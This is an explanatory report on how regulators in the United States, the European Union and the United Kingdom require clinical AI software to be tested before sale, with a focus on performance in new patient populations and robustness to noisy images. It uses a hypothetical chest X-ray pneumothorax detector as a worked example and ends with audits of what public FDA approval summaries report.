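# Testing medical AI before approval: performance in new populations and robustness to noise

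## How medical AI reaches the market and what a performance test measures

A clinical AI system is machine-learning software that informs or makes medical decisions. It may mark a suspicious shadow on a scan, move an urgent case up a radiologist's list or advise on treatment. Where the law treats such software as a medical device, the developer must provide evidence to get permission to sell it. Pre-market evaluation consists of this evidence and the official review of it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts the review. Lunde (2026) reports that FDA clearance often leads to worldwide sale, including in poorer countries where nobody has checked the product under local conditions.

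No evaluation covers everything, so a regulator has to decide which tests to require first. A system may perform poorly on patients, hospitals or equipment unlike those in its training data, or when an image or measurement is of poor quality. Comparing these two risks requires some terms, which are easiest to explain with a hypothetical product.

### An imagined chest X-ray system

Suppose a company wants to sell software that finds pneumothorax, a condition in which air leaks into the space between the lung and chest wall and the lung collapses, on ordinary chest X-rays. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a similar product, DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which detects and localises suspected chest abnormalities (*FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) lists pneumothorax among its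 targets. The product is reportedly one of the first cleared chest X-ray systems derived from a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks.

The imagined company starts with 200,000 old X-rays from three big teaching hospitals. Each one needs a label, pneumothorax or none, which might come from a CT scan taken the same day or from the agreed view of three radiologists. The answer that a test treats as true is called the reference standard. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026), whose five authors all work at the FDA, names both of these sources.

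Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model then gives each new X-ray a score between 0 and 1. Before testing, the company locks the model, freezing those numbers so that the same image always gets the same score. If the model were not locked, the test results might not apply to the version that is eventually sold. A company that expects to retrain the model later can ask the FDA to agree to the changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), a June order in the Federal Register, covers a type of radiology measuring software that comes with such a plan.

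To turn a score into a finding, the company has to choose an operating threshold, the score above which the software reports a pneumothorax. It chooses 0.5, using images set aside for the purpose. It then tests the software on 1,000 X-rays that it did not use in training or in choosing the threshold, 100 of them with a pneumothorax. The software flags 90 of those 100 and leaves 810 of the other 900 unflagged.

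- Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the test classifies correctly: 90 / 100 = 90%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it classifies correctly: 810 / 900 = 90%.

Lower the threshold to 0.3 and the software might flag 96 of the 100, but leave only 720 of the 900 unflagged, for a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 80%. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a missed collapse does compared with a false alarm, and the test itself cannot settle that. (How many of the *flagged* patients are really ill is a different figure, which also depends on how common the disease is.)

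Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate change with the threshold, so developers often summarize performance across all thresholds with a single number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if three diseased patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four healthy patients score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are 12 ways to pair a diseased patient with a healthy one. The diseased patient scores higher in 11 of them, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

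The AUC depends only on the order of patients' scores, so it can stay high at a new hospital where the software fails. Suppose the X-ray machine there produces paler images, and every score falls by half. The order of the patients has not changed, so the AUC is still 0.92. But the highest score is now 0.45, below the threshold of 0.5, so the software misses every collapsed lung. An applicant who reports only an AUC has therefore not shown how the software performs at the threshold the hospital will use.

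### Whose images, and who reads them

If the 1,000 test X-rays come from the same three teaching hospitals as the training data, the company has run an internal test. The images are new, but they come from the same machines, technicians and mix of patients, so the test won't reveal weaknesses caused by training on only those three hospitals. External validation uses images from a source that wasn't used to build the model, such as a district hospital in another state.

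The company also chooses whether to test the software alone or the people using it. In a standalone test, the software analyzes the images by itself, and the company compares its output with the reference standard. All the figures above come from this kind of test. In a reader study, twenty radiologists might read 300 X-rays without the software and the same 300 with it some weeks later. The company then compares their sensitivity and specificity in the two rounds. Software that does well in a standalone test may not improve radiologists' performance if they dismiss its correct flags, and software with a mediocre standalone result may still help if it catches the cases that tired readers miss.

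When the FDA moved to ease its rules for detection software, it cited reader studies as a way to limit wrong results, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to reclassify CAD software to class II*. Not every product needs a reader study. Software that helps detect or diagnose disease often requires a clinical performance assessment, while a technical test may be enough for a simple measuring tool, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *Chapter 8. Artificial Intelligence-based Software*.

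The test also depends on what the software does. Detection software marks a place on the image, diagnostic software scores a finding that the radiologist has already picked out, and triage software moves urgent scans up for earlier review. The FDA does not accept that methods for evaluating one of these types carry over to another. It stated this position in April 2026, when it refused to exempt several types of radiology AI from its usual review (Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*).

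### The three American routes

The company now assembles its regulatory file. The file's central statement is the indication for use, which says what the device is for, and the performance data must support it. Delfino and colleagues explain that the FDA sorts devices by risk into class I (lowest), class II and class III (highest), and that most radiological imaging devices fall into class II. Devices reach the market by three main routes. The counts below come from *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026), which analysed every entry on the FDA's list of AI devices up to June 2026.

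| Route | When it applies | What the applicant must show | AI entries on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on sale | Substantial equivalence to that device, the predicate | 1,553 (96.2%) |
| De Novo | The device is new, of low to moderate risk, and has no predicate | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness under controls suited to the new type | 40 (2.5%) |
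| Premarket approval (PMA) | The device is high-risk | Safety and effectiveness in its own right | 21 (1.3%) |

The 510(k) route dominates largely because predicates are easy to find. In 2020 the FDA moved software that detects breast cancer on mammograms, lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay on dental X-rays into class II (Ridley, *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*). Every De Novo grant can also serve as a predicate for later applicants. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 grants opened product categories in which 181 clearances followed. The 510(k) route is also quicker. According to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, the FDA usually decides on a 510(k) in 90 review days and aims to decide on a De Novo request in 150.

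Equivalence is a relative standard, so its value depends on the predicate. Alshahrani cites earlier work by Muehlematter and colleagues, who traced the chains of predicates behind AI devices and found that many led back to products without AI. Comparing a device with such a product gives a regulator little information about how a learned model behaves on unfamiliar patients.

The 510(k) is still more than a formality. When the FDA refused a petition from the Australian company Harrison.ai in April 2026, it reviewed several years of applications under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. It had put every one of them on hold, in each case partly because of faults in the performance testing or its results, and many came from manufacturers that already had a similar product on the market. Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made such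 software unsafe. The FDA disagreed, Carey reports, because the true diagnosis is often unknown when the software is used. For example, a doctor may need a biopsy to learn whether a flag on a screening mammogram was right. That seems a good argument for testing before sale, when a reference standard is available.

### What is on the FDA's list

The list held 1,614 authorisations when Alshahrani copied it in October 2026, the latest dated 29 June. Merging versions of the same product leaves 1,195 distinct devices. Annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Radiology accounts for 1,230 entries (76.2%), so most of what is known about testing medical AI for the market concerns images. Cardiovascular medicine has 154 entries (9.5%) and neurology 73 (4.5%). Radiology's share peaked at 85.7% in 2020–2022 and has since fallen, although its absolute numbers keep growing.

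The true total is higher. FDA says on the list's page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the list is not comprehensive and that the agency finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and device classifications.

About a quarter of the entries (399) are scanners and other imaging machines with built-in AI, which may, for example, sharpen the picture or remove grain. Their tests can be quite different from the one described above. Delfino and colleagues note that many imaging devices enter the market with very general indications, based on laboratory measurements and overall ratings of image quality, and that their makers generally do not supply results for specific clinical tasks. A hospital that buys one may have no figure for how well doctors find a given disease on its images.

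### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union has no counterpart to the FDA for devices. Under its Medical Device Regulation, the maker of most diagnostic software chooses and pays a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority designates and supervises. The notified body audits the company's quality system and examines the technical and clinical evidence. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the company can put the CE mark on its product and sell it in every member state. The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements on transparency, risk management and accountability for high-risk AI systems (Shermatov, Robin and Geuna, 2026, *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry*).

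The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom. It registers devices, oversees the market and can order products withdrawn, but approved bodies, the British equivalent of notified bodies, do most of the review before sale for devices above the lowest risk class. Great Britain also accepts many devices with a CE mark, so European certification often determines what British hospitals can buy. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The MHRA has worked with the FDA and Health Canada on shared principles for good machine learning practice.

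### New patients and noisy images

After authorisation, the imagined company sells its software to a hospital in a town where many people have scars from old tuberculosis. The X-rays are clear, but the training data contained few such scars, and the software flags their edges as collapsed lungs. This is a failure of generalisation, which is how well performance holds up on patients, sites, equipment or periods not represented in development. External validation is the natural way to look for such failures.

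An image can be poor even when the patient is just like those in the training data and is scanned at one of the three original teaching hospitals. Setting the exposure too low makes the image grainy, and a breath at the wrong moment blurs it. Grain is noise, which is random variation in the input, while blur from movement is an artifact, a structured flaw. Because the patient and the disease haven't changed, a system with good robustness to noise would give nearly the same score as it would on a clear image. A developer can check this with a stress test, by damaging good images on purpose and counting what the software then misses.

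A reader's impression of image quality is a poor substitute for a count of missed disease, because a clean-looking image can fail to show disease that is present. In a study of liver CT by Jensen and colleagues, described by Delfino and colleagues, three readers rated low-dose scans reconstructed by AI slightly higher for quality than conventional scans at the standard dose (3.6 against 3.4 out of 5). Yet they found only 136 of 161 tumours on the AI images, compared with 159 on the conventional ones. The study changed the dose and the reconstruction method together, so it cannot show which change led readers to find 23 fewer tumours.

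New populations and noisy images often occur together. For example, a poor rural hospital might have a twenty-year-old X-ray machine that produces grainy images, and patients who come in later and with more lung damage. If external validation there finds a sensitivity of 78%, down from 90%, the drop is a warning, but the cause could be the machine, the patients or both. A stress test can help to separate them. The company adds the same grain to its original 1,000 X-rays. If sensitivity drops to 79%, the machine probably explains most of the loss, but if it stays at 89%, the patients are the likelier cause. The distinction matters because training on more varied patients will do little about a bad detector. And if most of the hospital's patients belong to one ethnic group, a breakdown by ethnicity will show a gap that a newer machine might close.

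FDA rule text in the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage* (2020) calls for results broken down by factors that could distort them, such as imaging equipment. How precisely sensitivity can be estimated for each group depends on the number of diseased patients in it. If the software finds 90 of 100 pneumothoraces, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity (roughly, the range of true values that fit the result) runs from 83% to 94%. If only ten of the 100 were imaged on old machines and the software found nine of them, the interval for old machines runs from 60% to 98%.

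## What regulators require developers to test

No U.S. rule sets how many X-rays from old machines the imagined company must test its AI on. For most radiology AI, the company needs enough to report a separate result for those X-rays with a confidence interval, and FDA reviewers decide whether the interval is narrow enough. European and British device laws are even less detailed.

The rules also differ in legal force. A regulation binds every developer it covers, once it applies. Guidance describes what a regulator would like to see, but developers can satisfy the law in another way. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, quotes the FDA's standard statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". Companies still have a good reason to follow guidance, because the agency that wrote it also decides on their applications.

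### Special controls for radiology AI

Class II devices generally have to meet special controls, which are requirements the FDA writes for a specific type of device. The controls for radiology software are binding regulations in part 892 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A product that doesn't meet the controls for its type falls into class III and needs premarket approval, according to FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026).

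Some products were allowed an easier route to market on the condition that they meet special controls. FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved detection software into class II, replacing premarket approval with special controls and 510(k) review. Four sections of the Code of Federal Regulations now cover most software that reads scans.

| Section | What the software does | What the developer must show |
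|---|---|---|
| 892.2060 | Characterises lesions that may be cancer | Readers perform better with it; standalone results |
| 892.2070 | Marks places on an image that may be abnormal | Readers perform better with it |
| 892.2080 | Moves urgent scans up for review | Effective triage, such as a shorter time to review; standalone results |
| 892.2090 | Finds, locates and characterises disease | Standalone accuracy, including location; better performance by readers like the intended users |

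The American College of Radiology (ACR) lists the same four types in its comments on Harrison.ai's petition to exempt some radiology AI from 510(k) review.

All four sections use nearly the same wording about populations. The test set must contain "sufficient numbers of cases from important cohorts", and the eCFR text gives examples of cohorts, including those defined by confounders, other diseases or the way the image was made. For the chest X-ray software, a confounder could be a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Software that has learned to spot the tube will do well on treated patients but miss collapsed lungs in untreated ones. The other diseases could include the old tuberculosis scars that the software mistook for collapsed lungs. Image cohorts could include X-rays taken on a portable machine or at a low exposure.

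The sample is large enough if the developer can estimate performance in each cohort, with a confidence interval, for the intended patients and equipment. The rules set no maximum width for the interval, but the width greatly affects how many patients the developer must test. Suppose the true sensitivity is about 90% and a regulator wants to know it to within 5 percentage points either way. The developer then needs about 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or 138, diseased patients. For a margin of 10 points, 35 are enough. One in ten X-rays in the company's own test set shows a pneumothorax, so the tighter margin would take almost 1,400 X-rays for each type of machine. On a literal reading, a company also meets the requirement for old machines if it tests ten diseased patients on them and reports an interval from 60% to 98%.

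The section on combined detection and diagnosis, 892.2090, is stricter about the mix of patients. It requires a test set that represents the typical patient population, and the developer may add extra cases of one kind (enrichment) only to reach sufficient numbers in a cohort. Enrichment can distort overall sensitivity. Suppose the software finds 90% of collapsed lungs on X-rays from modern machines and 70% on those from old machines, and old machines take 5% of diseased patients' X-rays in practice. Overall sensitivity is then 89%. If old machines supply 30% of the diseased cases in the test set, it falls to 84%. Enrichment with easy cases would raise it, which is presumably why the FDA limits enrichment.

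None of the four sections requires a stress test. The cohort results can provide some information about noise if the developer reports results for low-exposure images, which tend to be grainy. Otherwise, poor image quality appears only in the labelling requirements, as an example of the situations the label must warn about because the device may fail or perform below expectations. This warning is weak protection, because a radiologist who reads it does not learn how grainy an X-ray has to be before the software starts to miss things, and the developer is not required to measure this.

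The newer rule for measuring software, section 892.2055, goes a little further. eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan* (2026) requires a description of the training data, including patient demographics and image acquisition, and a test set independent of the data used in development. The four older sections do not state this independence requirement. An independent test set is not necessarily an external one, however. A random tenth of the patients from the same three teaching hospitals that supplied the training data would meet this requirement if the company set them aside before training.

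The broadest wording applies to devices that help staff take better images. Section 892.2100 requires the maker to measure performance with representative users and patients under the expected conditions of use, and to discuss how far the results generalise. The maker can use clinical testing, or physical or virtual models that capture clinical variability. Oddly, the FDA does not require the same explicit discussion of generalisation from makers of devices that look for cancer on scans.

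Part of the explanation may be how the FDA writes these controls. It often drafts them while deciding one company's De Novo request, and later applicants with the same type of device must meet them. Section 892.2055 grew out of a request by Caption Health, whose software estimates how much of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The FDA granted that request in February 2023 and put the controls into the code in June 2026. On 30 November 2026 it codified two more sets, both dating from December 2023, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). One covers software that analyses pictures from a swallowed camera, and the other covers software that predicts how tissue will respond to ablation, a treatment that deliberately destroys it.

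### The draft guidance of January 2025

The older special controls do not specify where the test images should come from. The FDA addressed that question in January 2025 in draft guidance on AI-enabled device software functions. The draft is advisory and covers AI devices in every specialty.

FDA generally recommends that test data come from different sites from the development data, and that the team building the model have no access to the test data. It considers a single site generally inadequate for judging whether the data represent the intended patients. It says at least three geographically diverse American sites or health systems "may be appropriate", which is the closest any of the American provisions discussed here comes to a minimum number.

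The FDA's reasoning starts from the shortcuts a model can learn, and one of its examples is a ruler in photographs of melanoma. If a clinic places a ruler beside suspicious moles but not harmless ones, a model can score well by looking for the ruler. It will also pass a test on new photographs from the same clinic, because they contain the same clue. The mistake shows up only in tests on photographs from a clinic that uses rulers differently. The FDA gives a similar warning about disease cases that all come from one scanner.

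The FDA's draft guidance recommends that developers report results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and equipment, and for each operating threshold if the device has several. The FDA notes that good overall performance can hide poor performance in a subgroup, which may narrow the population for which the company can sell the device. Developers who validate abroad must explain how their patients and medical practice compare with those in the United States. The FDA also says that AI devices may need a higher share of American data than other devices do.

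The draft covers noise in more detail than the special controls do, but neither calls for tests on deliberately damaged inputs. Developers should describe the conditions under which they collected data, such as whether a patient was walking or lying in intensive care, where these could affect the signal. They may process test data only in ways that match real use, so they can't delete blurred X-rays from the test set unless the product itself would reject them. Mondaq's legal summary *AI may make your device more efficient* simplifies this to a rule that developers should not clean test data. If the product does reject poor images, the developer should describe the quality check. A hospital would also want to know how many images the check rejects, since software that rejects every difficult X-ray can have high sensitivity on the rest.

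The draft also covers repeatability, the agreement between repeated measurements of the same patient under the same conditions. A useful test compares two exposures of one patient, which differ slightly in image noise and the patient's position, because a locked model gives the same result whenever it processes the same file. If the threshold is 0.5 and the score drops from 0.55 on the first image to 0.45 on the second, the software reports the finding only on the first. This test measures the effect of ordinary variation between images, but not how the software performs with a worn-out machine, unless the developer used one.

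As of early December 2026, the FDA has not finalised this guidance, and its pages are still marked "Not for Implementation". The FDA listed finalising it as a second-tier goal in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, but on 1 October named it among its top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Two large trade associations criticised the draft, arguing that it partly repeated existing guidance, according to McCarty (2025), in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*.

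Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, has described these expectations more firmly than the rules do. She told a conference in April 2026 that developers are required to train all AI algorithms on data reflecting the intended population and should validate them in that population (MedTech Dive, 2026). The four older radiology sections regulate the test set but have no such requirement for training data.

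### Planned changes after authorisation

If the company learns that its software does badly on old machines, it will probably want to retrain the software. A significant change to a cleared device normally needs a new submission, unless a predetermined change control plan already covers it. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. FDA first finalised this guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It applies to the 510(k), De Novo and PMA routes. The guidance is advisory, but Congress authorised the plans themselves by statute in 2022.

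The imagined company could propose to add 20,000 X-rays from older machines, retrain the model and run the new version on a test set the training team has never seen. It might promise to release the new version only if sensitivity reaches 88% overall and 85% on older machines. If sensitivity on older machines is only 83%, the company can't release the new version under the plan. Unlike the special controls, the plan includes a pass mark. The company chooses it and the FDA decides whether to accept it.

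Such a plan can let a company fix a model that generalises poorly faster than a new application would. It can also make a test set less reliable through repeated use. If the company tries ten retrained versions on the same X-rays and releases the one with the best score, some of the apparent gain will be luck. A careful plan would limit the number of attempts or require new test images.

Users may not notice that the software has changed. The June 2026 order for measuring software lists this as a health risk, because a doctor who misunderstands a change may misuse the device. FDA therefore requires the labelling to state that a plan exists, describe the changes made and the current performance, and explain how users will be told of further changes.

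### Decision-support software outside FDA review

Some clinical software faces no pre-market evaluation in the United States, however unfamiliar the patients it meets. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitors.
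- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional, not a patient.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software.

These conditions are law, but the FDA's guidance on them is advisory. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA revised this guidance in January 2026, in one of two unannounced changes that exempted some decision-support tools and wellness features. Under the previous version, software generally had to offer a list of options to stay outside the device rules. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce those rules when software gives a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

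The chest X-ray product still needs authorisation because it analyses images. A program that reads a patient's age, weight and kidney results and recommends one dose of an antibiotic may not need it. The safeguard is the doctor's ability to check the program's reasoning, which works well if the program applies a published guideline, but less well if a model learned the dose from one hospital's records. A doctor elsewhere can see which kidney result the program used, but is unlikely to notice that hardly anyone in the training data was over eighty.

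Under the EU's classification rules, by contrast, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher, and a notified body must review it.

### The European Union

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied since May 2021 and is binding. Its first annex requires makers to design software so that it works repeatably, reliably and in line with its intended use, and to validate it according to the state of the art. Article 61 requires a clinical evaluation, in which the maker gathers and assesses clinical data on the device. The evaluation plan must name the intended patient groups. The maker specifies and justifies the level of clinical evidence, and the notified body, where there is one, examines the justification.

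In 2020 the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities, issued advice that divides the evidence for software into three parts. The maker should show that the output has a valid link to the medical condition, that the software produces the output accurately from its inputs, and that the output is useful in patients. The committee lists generalisability and the expected quality of input data among the technical characteristics. Neither the MDR nor this advice contains the American requirement for enough cases from each cohort to calculate a confidence interval for the result.

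The AI Act would fill some of this gap. Article 10 requires that the data used to train, tune and test a high-risk system be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the geographical, behavioural and functional setting where people will use the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Makers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use, and the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in its surroundings. A grainy X-ray is arguably such an inconsistency. If so, Article 15 is the clearest legal duty on noise in any of the three jurisdictions, although it does not specify a stress test or a noise level.

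However, neither article applies to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation published on 24 July 2026, moved the start date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law firm Taylor Wessing calls this a one-year delay, from August 2027, while MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's trade association, counts from August 2026, the Act's general start date. The Commission had proposed tying the start date to the completion of technical standards, but Parliament and the Council insisted on a fixed date.

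Cuatrecasas explains that a maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before that date can also keep selling the same design without meeting the new duties, unless it changes the design significantly. This could discourage improvements, because a company that redesigns its software to work better on unfamiliar patients may have to comply with Articles 10 and 15, which it would avoid by leaving the software alone.

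The amendment also makes some subgroup testing easier. EU law specially protects data on health and ethnicity, which can make it hard to check whether a system performs worse for some groups. A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if synthetic or anonymised data would not suffice, but it does not require them to look for bias.

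Industry and legislators have argued over whether medical devices should be subject to both the AI Act and device law. The AI Act treats a device as high-risk if AI is the product itself or a safety component, and the device needs assessment by an outside body. Taylor Wessing concludes that this covers the vast majority of AI devices. MedTech Europe wanted the AI duties written into device law alone to avoid overlapping obligations, and Parliament proposed something similar. The final text moved the AI duties into product-specific law only for machinery. For medical devices, it lets the Commission waive particular AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones.

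The objection about duplication has some force where the MDR and the AI Act require the same thing, as on risk management, because a second set of paperwork there would protect nobody. It is less convincing for data and robustness. The MDR's general wording on reliability covers both, but a manufacturer can comply without checking whether its test data represent patients in another country. The matter remains open because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to revise the MDR and make device law the main framework, with the AI Act applying to devices only to a limited extent. If the proposal passes, protection for new populations will depend on how much of the AI Act's Articles 10 and 15 legislators copy into device law.

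### The United Kingdom and the international draft

British law has no test requirements specific to AI. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002, as amended, are binding and are still based on the EU directives that the MDR replaced. They require makers to design software for repeatability, reliability and performance, to validate it, and to carry out a clinical evaluation. Their older classification rules leave some diagnostic software in the lowest class, where the maker declares conformity itself. A hospital in Great Britain may therefore be able to buy a new product that a French hospital could not buy until a notified body had reviewed the evidence.

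The MHRA's advice is more specific than the law. Under the machine learning principles it shares with the FDA and Health Canada, developers should use data that represent the intended patients, keep test sets independent of training sets, and test under clinically relevant conditions. More rules may follow. The government has set up a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare. In October 2026, American and British officials were still working on frameworks for generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

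The FDA and the MHRA both belong to the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), which tries to bring national rules closer together. Its latest document, the draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (7 April 2026), is neither regulation nor guidance. In it, the forum asks makers to use data covering the full range of patients, sites, equipment and equipment settings that a model will encounter in practice. The draft gives unusual attention to groups that data sets often leave out, such as Indigenous populations and remote communities. Where a maker can't reasonably include enough people from these groups, the forum suggests telling users so and adding safeguards, such as further validation at the local hospital.

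Developers short of data can rotate X-rays or change their brightness to make a training set more varied, or generate synthetic patients with a rare disease. IMDRF accepts that this can help with development but doubts whether synthetic data can replace human data in validation. It asks developers to document how they produced such data and why the data suit the purpose. It lets developers set their own acceptance criteria and thresholds, which they should specify while planning the product. Setting them early at least prevents developers from choosing a threshold for success after seeing the results.

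### Why the rules leave the numbers open

Regulators have good reasons not to write a single pass mark into law. A missed pneumothorax can kill within hours, whereas a missed early tooth cavity can usually wait until the next check-up, so products that detect them need different sensitivities. Noise is even harder to standardise, because a level of grain set for CT scans can't be applied to heart tracings, and developers could train their models to withstand exactly the level in the rule. Fixed sample sizes would also exclude products for rare diseases, since a country may not have 138 patients in every subgroup.

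The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework can delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber acknowledges that a framework can be too lax as well as too strict. It was responding to a discussion paper on generative AI devices from FDA (2026), but its warning also applies to AI that reads scans.

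Flexibility is a problem because the company choosing the test also profits from passing it. It can define its subgroups so broadly that "older machines" include many that are still quite good, or report an interval too wide to be useful. Reviewers can object, and those at the FDA evidently do. Carey reported that the agency put every application under one product code on hold, partly over performance testing. This is reassuring about the reviewers, but it also suggests that the written rules do not tell developers clearly enough what evidence to submit. In Europe, many separate notified bodies make these judgements, and they may not all apply the same standard.

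Most of the arguments for flexibility concern the pass mark, and they are weaker against requiring developers to run a particular test and report the result. A regulator could require every maker of chest X-ray software to publish the software's sensitivity at half the usual exposure, without deciding in advance what sensitivity is good enough. None of the provisions in the table does this.

| Provision | Status, December 2026 | Test or duty | Pass mark | Minimum number of sites | Noise level |
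|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US special controls, 892.2060–2090 | Binding, in force | Results for patient and image-acquisition subgroups | None | None | None; label warning on poor images |
| US special controls, 892.2055 | Binding, in force | Subgroup results on an independent test set | None | None | None; label warning on poor images |
| FDA draft guidance, January 2025 | Advisory, not final | Testing at new sites; subgroup analysis; repeatability | None | None; suggests at least three US sites | None |
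| FDA guidance on change plans, August 2025 | Advisory, final | Validation of each planned change | Company proposes, FDA reviews | None | None |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding, in force | Clinical evaluation; repeatable and reliable performance | Maker justifies its own | None | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Binding on devices from 2 August 2028 | Representative data; accuracy; resilience to errors | "Appropriate" level | None | None |
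| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Binding, in force | Clinical evaluation; repeatable and reliable performance | Maker justifies its own | None | None |
| IMDRF draft, April 2026 | Neither regulation nor guidance | Data covering patients, equipment and sites | Maker sets its own | Suggests several data sources | Lists unfamiliar inputs as a risk |

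## What the public approval files show was tested

The rules set so few numerical requirements that how thoroughly a company tests its software depends on its own choices and on what reviewers will accept. The full file it sends to the FDA is confidential, but outsiders can read a public summary, which the company normally writes on the 510(k) route. Some summaries describe a validation study in a few sentences and others in several pages, according to Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. The FDA's own account of its reasoning, called a decision summary, is much rarer. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found one for only 46 of 903 AI devices.

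In 2021 Wu and colleagues read the 130 summaries then available and recorded what kind of study each described. Several teams have since done the same for many more devices. Their counts differ a lot, even though they used mostly the same documents.

### Clinical studies and the patients in them

The most cited count comes from Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. They checked whether the FDA's website reported a clinical performance study for each of the 903 devices on the agency's list at the end of August 2024. It did for 505 devices (55.9%). For another 218 (24.1%), the company stated that it had done no such study, and for the remaining 180 (19.9%), the website had no information either way.

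The term covers a wide range of work. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, meaning they ran finished software on old scans from a hospital archive. Another 41 followed patients forward in time without randomising them, and 12 were randomised trials. The public documents don't describe the design of the other 259.

Fewer approval files report performance figures than report studies. Windecker and colleagues found a reported sensitivity for 183 devices, about one in five on the list, and an AUC for 82. Most of the published figures were above 80%. A few devices had a high AUC but very low sensitivity or specificity. The imagined chest X-ray software had the same problem when a hospital's paler images halved every score it gave.

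Only 145 of the 505 studies came with sex-specific data (16% of all 903 devices), and only 117 came with data by age group (13% of all devices). Windecker and colleagues acknowledge that some of these gaps are harmless, because software that only sorts scans into a work list may not need a clinical study.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (JAMA Health Forum, 2025) covers 691 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. Companies reported the number of test sites for 127 of them (18.4%), with a median of four, and the sample size for 323 (46.7%), with a median of 300. They broke down results by patient group for 60 devices (8.7%). Of these, 49 had results by sex, 37 by age, 17 by race or ethnicity and one by skin tone.

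Estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points requires 138 patients with the disease. Even if half of the patients in a sample of 300 have the disease, the sample includes only 150 of them, which is enough for one overall estimate but not for separate estimates for men and women, let alone for each type of scanner.

Reporting has improved somewhat. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025), which covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024, found the race or ethnicity of test patients in 15.5% of summaries, compared with 3.6% in an earlier review of devices up to 2023. It found both sensitivity and specificity in 29.2%. The amount of detail varied widely between devices. For a sleep apnoea alert, the audit listed a sensitivity of 66.3%, a specificity of 98.5% and a test group that was 56.5% female and 23.1% Black.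 It found none of these figures for a wearable heart monitor that detects an irregular rhythm. If the sleep apnoea summary gives only the make-up of the test group, readers still can't tell whether the device missed a larger share of cases in Black participants than in others.

### Trials that measured patients' health

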